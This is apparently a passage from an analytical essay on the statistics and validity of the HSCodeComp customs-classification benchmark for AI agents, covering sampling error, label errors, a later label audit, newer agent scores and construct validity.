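The standard error also assumes that results on different products are independent. Most of HSCodeComp's codes occur only once, but the paper's counts imply that 13 codes account for 171 products, more than a quarter of the set. Whether an agent understands one of those codes may determine whether it gets a dozen products right or wrong.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, shows how much this can matter. A set of 100 math problems made from 100 different templates gave scores with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When the 100 problems were variants of only ten templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points. The textbook correction multiplies the standard error by

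√(1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of related questions in each group and ρ measures how alike the results are within a group, from 0 for no more alike than any others to 1 for identical.

HSCodeComp's groups differ in size, so m − 1 has to be replaced by the average number of other products that share a product's code, which is at least 3.9. The value of ρ for HSCodeComp is unknown, but Qiu estimated about 0.74 for variants of a math problem and about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project. These values would widen the margin from 3.9 points to 7.6 and 4.2 points respectively. The value for two watches under the same code is probably somewhere in between. Lan and colleagues could calculate ρ from the agents' individual answers in a few minutes.

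In benchmarks that use a model judge, the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions are further sources of error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that standard errors that ignore both were 53% to 70% too small in two applications. HSCodeComp's exact-match scoring avoids this problem.

### Twenty products against twenty-one

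Lan and colleagues also report that open-source agents beat commercial ones, and call this surprising evidence of "superior rule adherence". They tested the commercial systems by hand on a subset of 49 products. On that subset, SmolAgents and AWorld scored 42.86%, Google's Gemini Deep Research 40.81%, Manus 30.61% and Grok DeepSearch 26.53%.

The two open-source agents therefore each got 21 of the 49 products right, compared with 20 for Gemini, the best commercial system, 15 for Manus and 13 for Grok. The Wilson interval for 21 out of 49 runs from 30% to 57%, and for 20 out of 49 from 28% to 55%. These intervals overlap almost entirely, so the one-product difference doesn't show which kind of agent follows rules better, or whether SmolAgents does so better than Gemini.

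The deficits of Manus and Grok are larger, but judging them properly requires a paired comparison, which compares two agents' answers product by product. Only products that exactly one of the two gets right count, because the rest don't show which agent is better. SmolAgents beat Grok by eight products, but the published totals don't show how many products they disagreed on. If SmolAgents got all of Grok's 13 right and eight more, the split is 8 to 0, and two equally good agents would produce a split that lopsided less than 1% of the time. If they disagreed on 16 products and the split was 12 to 4, the figure is about 8%.

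For one pair of systems, Lan and colleagues provide nearly enough detail to do this on the full set. GPT-5 without tools got 183 products right, and SmolAgents, working from text, got 270. Their chart shows 113 products that only SmolAgents got right. It shows 25 that only GPT-5 got right, although the totals require 26. Let b and c be these two counts, 113 and 26. The difference in scores is (b − c) / n, or 13.8 points, and its standard error is

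√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n,

which is 1.8 points. The 95% interval for the improvement is 10.3 to 17.3 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from different sets of products would give 8.5 to 19.0, because it would count the luck of drawing easy or hard products twice.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared a very large number of model pairs and found that, on many benchmarks, the paired standard error is about the same as the standard error of a single model's score. Readers can therefore estimate the paired error when only the totals are known. For HSCodeComp it is 2 points, so two agents need to differ by roughly 4 points, or 25 products, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. SmolAgents' lead of 1.4 points over AWorld on the full set is well below that threshold, but its lead of 7.3 points over WebSailor is above it.

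Six frameworks make fifteen pairs to compare, so one or two may pass the test by luck. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired formula so that researchers can first test all the models together.

### What wrong labels do to the gap

A larger sample shrinks sampling error but does nothing about wrong gold labels. Let e be the share of products with a wrong label, a the solver's accuracy on the products with right labels, and s the share of wrong labels that the solver reproduces. The measured score is then

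(1 − e)a + es.

Suppose 8% of the labels are wrong. A perfect solver that works independently of the annotators has a = 1 and s = 0, and scores 92%. An expert who makes three quarters of the annotators' mistakes and no others has s = 0.75, and scores 92% + 6% = 98%. The expert therefore scores 6 points higher than the solver, even though the solver's true accuracy is 6 points higher (100% against 94%).

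Only errors that the experts share with the labels can make the experts' lead look bigger than it is. Wrong labels that nobody reproduces lower both scores by the same proportion, so the measured gap is slightly too small. If 5% of HSCodeComp's labels were wrong in this way, the true scores would be 100% for the experts and 49.3% for the agent. The share can't be higher than 5%, because the experts scored 95% and would be marked wrong on every question with such a label.

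A wrong label inflates the gap most when the experts gave the same wrong code and the agent gave the right one. Correcting it lowers the experts' count of correct answers by one and raises the agent's by one, so the gap shrinks by two products. If e percent of the labels are wrong, the true gap is therefore at least 48.2 − 2e points. For the gap to disappear, at least 24.1% of the labels, or about 152 products, would have to be wrong. The agent would also have to be right on all of those products, although it matches the gold label on only about 62% of the others.

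In a less extreme, more informative case, the experts reproduce three quarters of the wrong labels and give the right code for the rest, while the agent gives the right code for half of the mislabeled products and never reproduces a wrong label. Each percentage point of wrong labels then makes the true gap one point smaller than the measured gap. The table gives the true gap under each assumption, with a dash where an expert score of 95% would be impossible.

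| Wrong labels | Nobody shares the errors | Experts share three quarters | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49.2 | 46.2 | 44.2 |
| 5% | 50.7 | 43.2 | 38.2 |
| 8% | – | 40.2 | 32.2 |
| 15% | – | 33.2 | 18.2 |
| 24.1% | – | – | 0 |

In the middle case, at most 20% of the labels can be wrong, since the experts would lose a quarter of those products. The gap would still be 28 points.

Most known label error rates are well below the rate needed to explain the gap. *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) cites an average of 3.3% for ten widely used datasets. It also cites a rate of 23.7% for one dataset, which it attributes to the annotation guidelines rather than careless annotators. HSCodeComp's experts also worked from a flawed guideline, so a high rate of shared errors is possible, but the guideline's flaws don't affect most products.

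The assumption that people share errors has good support. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) notes that researchers often treat labeling mistakes as random, although work in other fields has long found patterns in them, for instance because some items are harder than others. Agreement among annotators can't reveal shared mistakes, but *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that it puts an upper limit on their accuracy: if the members of a large panel agree with each other on 98% of items, their average true accuracy is at most about 99%.

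Models can also reproduce label errors. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) found one model that agreed with 78% of the wrong labels detected in a group of benchmarks, while similar models agreed with 38%. Land considers this consistent with the model having seen the benchmark data or been tuned too closely to it. If 8% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, that 40-point difference in agreement would add 3.2 points to a model's score without any difference in real ability.

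### When label errors begin to decide the result

Label errors matter less the further agents are from a perfect score. In *TamilEOT* (2026), a study of detecting when a speaker has finished, the labels were about 97.1% accurate and the best model scored 86.13%, which left a gap of about 11 points that label errors couldn't explain. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) tested the effect of label errors by accepting answers that matched either the gold label or a second, independent labeler's. The two labels agreed on 96.5% of 1,065 items, and accepting either one raised the model's accuracy only from 86.9% to 88.0%.

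Label errors matter more when models score near the top of a benchmark. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) examined benchmarks that models had almost solved, and found that faulty labels or questions caused most of the apparent mistakes in many of them. Cleaning one benchmark cut the average number of errors per model from 18.8 to 4.3. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in a test of choosing the right dictionary sense of a word. For years, models were so much less accurate than the labels that a few percent of wrong labels made no difference. The best models now score around 95%, so wrong labels can decide which one ranks first.

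HSCodeComp is still in the first situation but moving toward the second. In the worst case, 15% of the labels would have to be wrong to remove the gap for the newer agent, which scored 65.0%, compared with 24.1% for the agent that scored 46.8%. For an agent that scored 90%, 2.5% wrong labels, or 16 products, would be enough. The fourth expert's recheck can't rule out a 2.5% error rate.

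## What a gap does and does not show

Experts scored 95.0% on HSCodeComp and the best agent in the paper scored 46.8%. Many readers will conclude that agents can't yet classify goods for customs. The two scores support that conclusion only if six other things are true:

1. The gold labels are right.
2. The experts and the agents did the same task.
3. The agents had a fair attempt, with suitable models and tools.
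4. The products in the benchmark represent the work.
5. The agents failed because they misapplied rules, and not because they lacked information or used obsolete codes.
6. The result still holds.

Problems with the choice of products can be more serious than problems with the labels, which mostly change the size of the gap. Even a perfectly measured gap on marketplace goods might not hold for the goods that other customs brokers handle.

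### A later audit of the labels

The main evidence that the labels are correct is agreement among the benchmark's own experts, including a recheck in which experts disagreed with 2% of a sample. A later test suggests a much higher error rate. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports results on all 632 products from a system built for the Chinese tariff. The team is different from the makers of TaxoBench, and three of its members work for Chinese customs. They compared only the first six digits of each code, because China and the United States share only those. The system matched 406 of the gold labels, or 64.2%.

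A separate language model then judged each of the 226 mismatches using the text of the tariff rules, and an expert with customs training confirmed or overruled each judgment.

| Finding | Products | Share of the mismatches | Share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules better support the system's code | 96 | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| The rules better support the gold label | 34 | 15.0% | 5.4% |
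| Professionals could reasonably disagree | 83 | 36.7% | 13.1% |
| The record or the label is faulty | 13 | 5.8% | 2.1% |

Several of the expert labels published in HSCodeComp are hard to defend. The experts put a pair of running shoes in the catch-all subheading, although the adjacent one names sports footwear. They put a complete video recorder among the parts for recorders, and loose pearls among articles made of pearls. They classified a self-adhesive screen film under "other articles of plastics", although their label for the PVC stickers depends on the heading for self-adhesive plastics. For a phone display, they did not use the heading for display modules that was added to the Harmonized System in 2022.

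The audit has faults too. Zhang and colleagues built the system whose answers they assessed, and they don't report hiding from the expert which code was the gold label. Some of their reasons conflict. They treat a replacement filter cartridge as a part in one case and a finished filter element as a complete apparatus in another. In two of the five published cases that they decide for the gold label, the reason they give supports the system's answer. For a bicycle padlock, they note that the system's answer, subheading 8301.10, names padlocks, but they still count it as wrong.

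They also miscalculate the accuracy they would get by counting the 96 better-supported codes and the 13 faulty cases as correct. They report about 85.8%, but (406 + 96 + 13) / 632 is 81.5%.

They also list the gold label for the GPS dog collar as 8543.70, while Lan and colleagues' HSCodeComp paper gives it as 8526.91.0040. Anyone with the dataset can check which label it contains. If it is 8543.70, the paper's puzzling remark that 8543 is correct would match the answer key, but the wording of the two headings is evidence against that label.

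Zhang and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and a panel with no stake in the result might uphold far fewer than 96. If it upheld half, 7.6% of the labels would be wrong within the first six digits. That is nearly four times the rate in the original recheck but still within that recheck's margin of error. Each wrong label can shrink the gap by at most two products, so the gap would still be at least 33 points for the agent that scored 46.8% and at least 15 for the company's newer agent, which scored 65.0%. If the panel upheld all 96, the newer agent's gap could disappear in the worst case, where the experts made all of those mistakes and the agent made none.

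The audit could also understate the problem because it covers only the mismatches, so it would miss any case where the system and the experts chose the same wrong code.

Exact match also accepts only one code for each of the 83 borderline products, about one in eight of the total, so an agent may have lost points on them for codes that a professional would defend. For example, a classifier could defend treating a speed controller for an electric motor as either a motor part or a power converter.

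### What the experts could see

Lan and colleagues gave the agents the tariff and past rulings, and scored agents and experts on the same ten-digit measure. But the annotators worked from each product's web page, and nobody outside the project knows what information the experts who scored 95.0% could see.

The paper partly answers this objection by giving agents some of the missing material. Product images raised the best agent's score by about four points, and opening web pages slightly lowered a text-only agent's score. Neither accounts for much of the 48-point gap. The agents may have used the pages badly, but that would be a weakness in the agents, not an unfair test condition.

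The annotators and the agents also couldn't ask the importer for more information, as a working broker can when a description doesn't show whether cough drops are candy or medicine. The published procedure doesn't mention the annotators contacting any sellers, so this probably doesn't bias the comparison, but it does make the test less like the job for both people and agents.

### Agents built for customs

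The HSCodeComp paper tests 23 models and agents and bases its main result on the best one, which favors the agents. But all 23 are general-purpose systems, and an importer who wanted to automate this work would choose or build a more specialized one.

Yuvraj and Devarakonda trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on customs rulings. On their ATLAS test, it got 40% of the ten-digit codes right, compared with 25.0% for GPT-5, and 57.5% of the six-digit codes. The test items came from the same database as the training material, so the advantage would probably be smaller on a seller's messy record. Still, the result suggests that training can achieve more than a general model's score indicates.

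Lan and colleagues report the opposite. They trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on 175,000 past rulings and had it predict the ten-digit code in one step. It got one product in 632 right (0.16%), and they conclude that this approach is practically infeasible.

The score is too low to support that conclusion. Thirteen codes account for 171 of the products, so the most common code must cover at least 14. A program that always gave that code would score at least 2.2%. A mistake in the training or in the format of the answers seems a more likely explanation for the low score than the difficulty of the task.

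An agent's design also affects its score. In *Knowing When to Ask*, Gao, Kang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 work down the tariff one level at a time. At each level it could choose a branch, go back, ask a question about the product, or jump to another part of the tariff when a note excluded the product from the current one. It got 50.8% of the ten-digit codes right on 1,181 products that a language model had extracted from US customs rulings. Accuracy fell by 3.8 points without the jumps and by 2.3 points without special instructions for the many lines called "Other".

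These effects are modest, but they come from knowledge of how the tariff works, which the general-purpose frameworks didn't have. The best result from the set-ups the paper covers is 46.8%. These effects and the newer agent's 65.0% make it hard to treat that figure as a limit on what agents can do.

### Which products are in the benchmark

Lan and colleagues sampled products according to the marketplace's sales volume and category statistics, and kept the sellers' long titles and inconsistent details. This is better than inventing products, and makes it reasonable to call the benchmark realistic.

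They then discarded any product that shared both its category and its ten-digit code with one already in the set. In the 2025 version, Lan and colleagues explain that this stops "common and easy-to-classify products" from dominating. The final paper still describes the set as closely mirroring the real distribution of products. The filter makes that doubtful, because a product type that sells a million times can carry the same weight as one that sells a hundred times.

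The effect on the score could be large. As an invented example, suppose that common products make up 80% of the parcels but only 20% of the benchmark after the filter. An agent gets 80% of the common products right and 38.5% of the rest. Its benchmark score is

0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 38.5% = 46.8%,

but it would classify

0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 38.5% = 71.7%

of the parcels correctly.

This assumes that agents find common products easier, which the published results only partly support. The hardest categories in the paper are small ones, such as novelty goods and men's clothing. But the systems averaged 18% accuracy on jewelry, the largest category with 106 products, and 47% on the 26 hair extensions and wigs. The categories are too broad to show whether the best-selling necklace is easier to classify than an unusual one. The company has the sales figures and could publish a score weighted by them.

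The paper also cites the 72.73% of its codes that occur only once as evidence that nobody filled the set with tricky items. The filter produces many of those single occurrences, so they are not evidence either way.

The benchmark covers 27 of the 96 chapters in the tariff, and its 352 codes are less than 2% of the ten-digit total. It has nothing from the chapters for cereals, medicines, rubber or unworked steel. That is reasonable for an online shop, but a grain importer can learn little from the score. The coverage also depends on the labels. Based on their audit, Zhang and colleagues would move a bundle of untreated human hair to Chapter 5 and a numbing cream for tattoos to Chapter 30, neither of which appears among the gold labels.

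### Misapplied rules and missing facts

Lan and colleagues present HSCodeComp as a test of rule application, so the cause of the failures matters as much as their number. Outdated codes can't explain most of them. The text-only version of the best agent gave 34 outdated codes and 10 invented ones, together 12% of its wrong answers.

Zhang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that agents misapply rules. Their system works in fixed stages. It retrieves about forty headings, narrows them to about ten, reads the legal notes that apply to those, and ranks what remains. It chose a different heading from the gold label for 158 products, and they traced where it had lost the labeled heading each time:

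| What happened to the labeled heading | Products |
|---|---|
| The search did not retrieve it | 35 |
| The system dropped it before reading the notes | 3 |
| The system dropped it after reading the notes | 16 |
| The system kept it but ranked another heading first | 102 |
| The final scoring step overruled it | 2 |

In most of these cases the system had the labeled heading and the notes but still chose another heading. The paper's own audit found the gold label better supported in only 34 of all 226 mismatches, so by that count at most a third of the 102 are clear mistakes in applying the rules. The rest are borderline products, faulty records or labels that the rules don't support.

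An agent can also fail because it never had a fact it needed. The category percentages in the HSCodeComp paper imply that every system it covers failed on the same 220 products, or 35% of the benchmark. Some of these products must be difficult to classify under the rules. For others, the record may omit the deciding fact, such as what a handle is made of, and some may have a wrong label. An auditor with little time should check these 220 products first.

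Gao and colleagues tried to supply the missing facts. Their full system scores each possible next step from 0 to 100, including the option of asking a question, and asks whenever that option gets at least 10 points. A second model, the helper, answers. The agent scored 69.3% on HSCodeComp at ten digits and 76.6% at six with this method.

However, the helper could read the descriptions of the tariff lines that lead to the gold label, but not their code numbers. If a description included "women's", the helper was instructed to answer that the product was for women. Gao and colleagues disclose this and treat the scores as upper bounds.

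They also ran the test on the products from customs rulings without that source, giving the helper only the product description. The agent's score fell from 67.0% to 48.2%. They attribute the drop to ambiguity that only someone who knows the product could resolve.

Their examples only partly support that explanation. In one, the agent asks whether cough drops are packaged as a medicine, a fact the importer could supply. In another, it asks whether the plastic coating or the textile base gives an artificial flower its essential character. The rules require the classifier to make that judgment, and the helper could make it correctly because it had the official answer. The 18.8 points therefore reflect help with applying the rules as well as missing facts.

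The hints evidently accounted for much of the improvement in other models too. DeepSeek V3 rose from 41.4% to 68.9% with the informed helper and overtook Claude Opus 4.6, which had started more than nine points ahead.

Even with such help, the agent missed about 31% of the products on HSCodeComp. It may not have asked the right questions, but it could ask about any product detail, so missing facts alone are unlikely to explain all of these failures. Both causes contribute to the 48-point gap, but none of these studies measures how much each contributes.

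### Results since the first agents

Lan and colleagues presented the final version of their paper in July 2026, but the models in it date from 2025. The table shows newer systems' scores on the same 632 products.

| System | Six digits | Ten digits | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolAgents with GPT-5 | 62.4% | 46.8% | Text and image, general search tools |
| The company's newer agent | Not given | 65.0% | Same company as the benchmark |
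| Zhang and colleagues | 64.2% | Not tested | Built for the Chinese tariff |
| Gao and colleagues | 76.6% | 69.3% | Helper had text from the path to the gold label |

Zhang and colleagues' system got only about 12 more products right at six digits than SmolAgents did, too few to rule out chance. Their system used a newer model, Qwen3.6-plus, with its separate reasoning step switched off, so the result is weak evidence about how well newer models perform with that step on.

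The newer agent's score of 65.0%, which leaves a gap of 30 points, is more informative. The score equals the share of products that at least one system in the original paper got right. The developers could have studied the benchmark while building the agent, so a test on new products would be a useful check.

These results don't include the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, so the 46.8% is a historical result and the current gap could be much smaller than 30 points.

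### BrowseComp after its human trial

BrowseComp scores can become outdated within a year. When Wei and colleagues introduced the benchmark in April 2025, OpenAI's research agent got about half the questions right. Claude Sonnet 4, also from 2025, scored only 12.2%, according to Alibaba International Digital Commerce. By March 2026, the company listed far higher scores for several Chinese models, including 67.5% for GLM-4.7, 67.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 74.9% for Kimi-K2.5. Anthropic's corrected figures for Claude Opus 4.6, published the same month, were 83.7% for a single agent and 86.6% for a team of agents. The developers used different tools and search limits, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the rise is too large for those differences to explain all of it.

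People got 25.3% of the questions right in BrowseComp's human trial. An agent had passed that score before anyone outside OpenAI saw the benchmark. Alibaba's Marco-DeepResearch-8B, a small model with about eight billion parameters, has since passed it too, with 31.4%.

These agents found the labeled answer more often than people did, but the people could stop after two hours and gave up on 71% of the questions. Agents don't get bored, and they can search for as long as their developers will pay, which is valuable to anyone looking for an obscure fact. But beating the human score is not enough to show that the small Marco model is a good investigator. On DeepSearchQA, where the answers are often complete lists, it scored 29.2%, while Kimi-K2.5 scored 77.1%.

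Concluding that an agent has expert ability because it has closed the gap requires most of the same assumptions as concluding that it lacks this ability because a gap remains. An agent that scored 95% on HSCodeComp would have matched the panel's codes for marketplace goods, but the score would not show whether it could classify industrial chemicals, recognize when it needed to question the importer, or defend its choice to a customs officer.

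A score of 95% could be a bad sign. If 7.6% of the labels are wrong, an agent could score that high only by repeating some of the panel's mistakes, perhaps because it had learned from the published answers.

### Whether a test measures the work

Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it claims to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in 1955 for traits that nobody can observe directly. They argued that no single score can establish validity, so researchers have to check whether the results fit the other findings they would expect if the test worked.

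One such check is whether tests of the same ability give similar results. The scores that Alibaba International Digital Commerce collected cover several tests of search agents:

| Model | GAIA, text only | xbench-DeepSearch | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.1 | 78.0 | 67.6 |
| Marco-DeepResearch-8B | 69.9 | 82.0 | 31.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3 | 64.6 | 12.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 61.9 | 72.0 | 67.5 |

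The gap between two models on one of the three tests is a poor guide to their gap on another. The small Marco model is 8 points ahead of GLM-4.7 on GAIA but 36 points behind it on BrowseComp. DeepSeek-V3.2 leads Claude Sonnet 4 by 7 points on one of these tests and 55 on the other. Differences in how developers ran the models may explain part of this, but such large changes would be surprising if the three tests measured a single ability.

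Scores on customs classification tests agree more closely. With the informed helper, the agent from Gao and colleagues scored 62.1% on ATLAS, 67.0% on their own set of rulings and 69.3% on HSCodeComp. This suggests that all three tests measure roughly the same thing, although the helper may have made the scores more similar.

The broader claim for HSCodeComp has less support. Lan and colleagues treat customs as a representative test of the rule application that law and medicine also require, but they don't show that agents with high scores on HSCodeComp also do well on legal or medical questions with similar rules. Legal work also differs from choosing a code from a tariff's fixed list, because a lawyer often has to work out what the question is.

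### Conclusions a gap can support

These scores are most reliable for ranking agents that ran under the same conditions. GPT-5 did better in SmolAgents than in WebSailor on the same products with the same standard tools, and the difference is too large to be due to chance. Wrong labels would affect both frameworks, so they are unlikely to reverse the ranking unless one framework's answers match many more of the wrong labels.

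Scores don't reliably rank agents tested under different conditions. Gao and colleagues list their 69.3% as an improvement of 22.5 points over the best earlier agent. Unlike theirs, that agent had no helper with access to the path to the answer, so the 22.5 points can't be credited to their method.

The scores can also help developers find where an agent fails, even without an expert score. Zhang and colleagues' system ranked the labeled heading first for 75.0% of the products and in the top three for 91.5%. Ranking those three better could therefore add up to 16.5 percentage points, while a better search would mainly help with the 35 products whose heading the system never retrieved. Zhang and colleagues also found recurring mistakes among the 34 cases they conceded, such as confusing cubic zirconia with rhinestones and synthetic stones, or watch cases with other watch parts. Developers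 can work on these mistakes after checking that the labels are sound.

The results give importers good reason to keep a person in charge of the final code. An agent that scores 65.0% still gives a different code from the experts for about one product in three, and a wrong code can lead to extra duty, held shipments or penalties. The reviewer should also consider codes the agent didn't suggest, because the labeled six-digit code was missing from the top three suggestions for 21.7% of the products in Zhang and colleagues' test.

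There is a case for review even if the gap is small. If Zhang and colleagues' system gets credit for every borderline product, every faulty record and the 96 codes that they judged better supported, it is clearly wrong on only 34 of the 632 products at six digits. But 83 of its answers would then count as correct only because a professional could defend them. Someone would still have to decide whether to file each of those codes, and take responsibility if customs disagreed.
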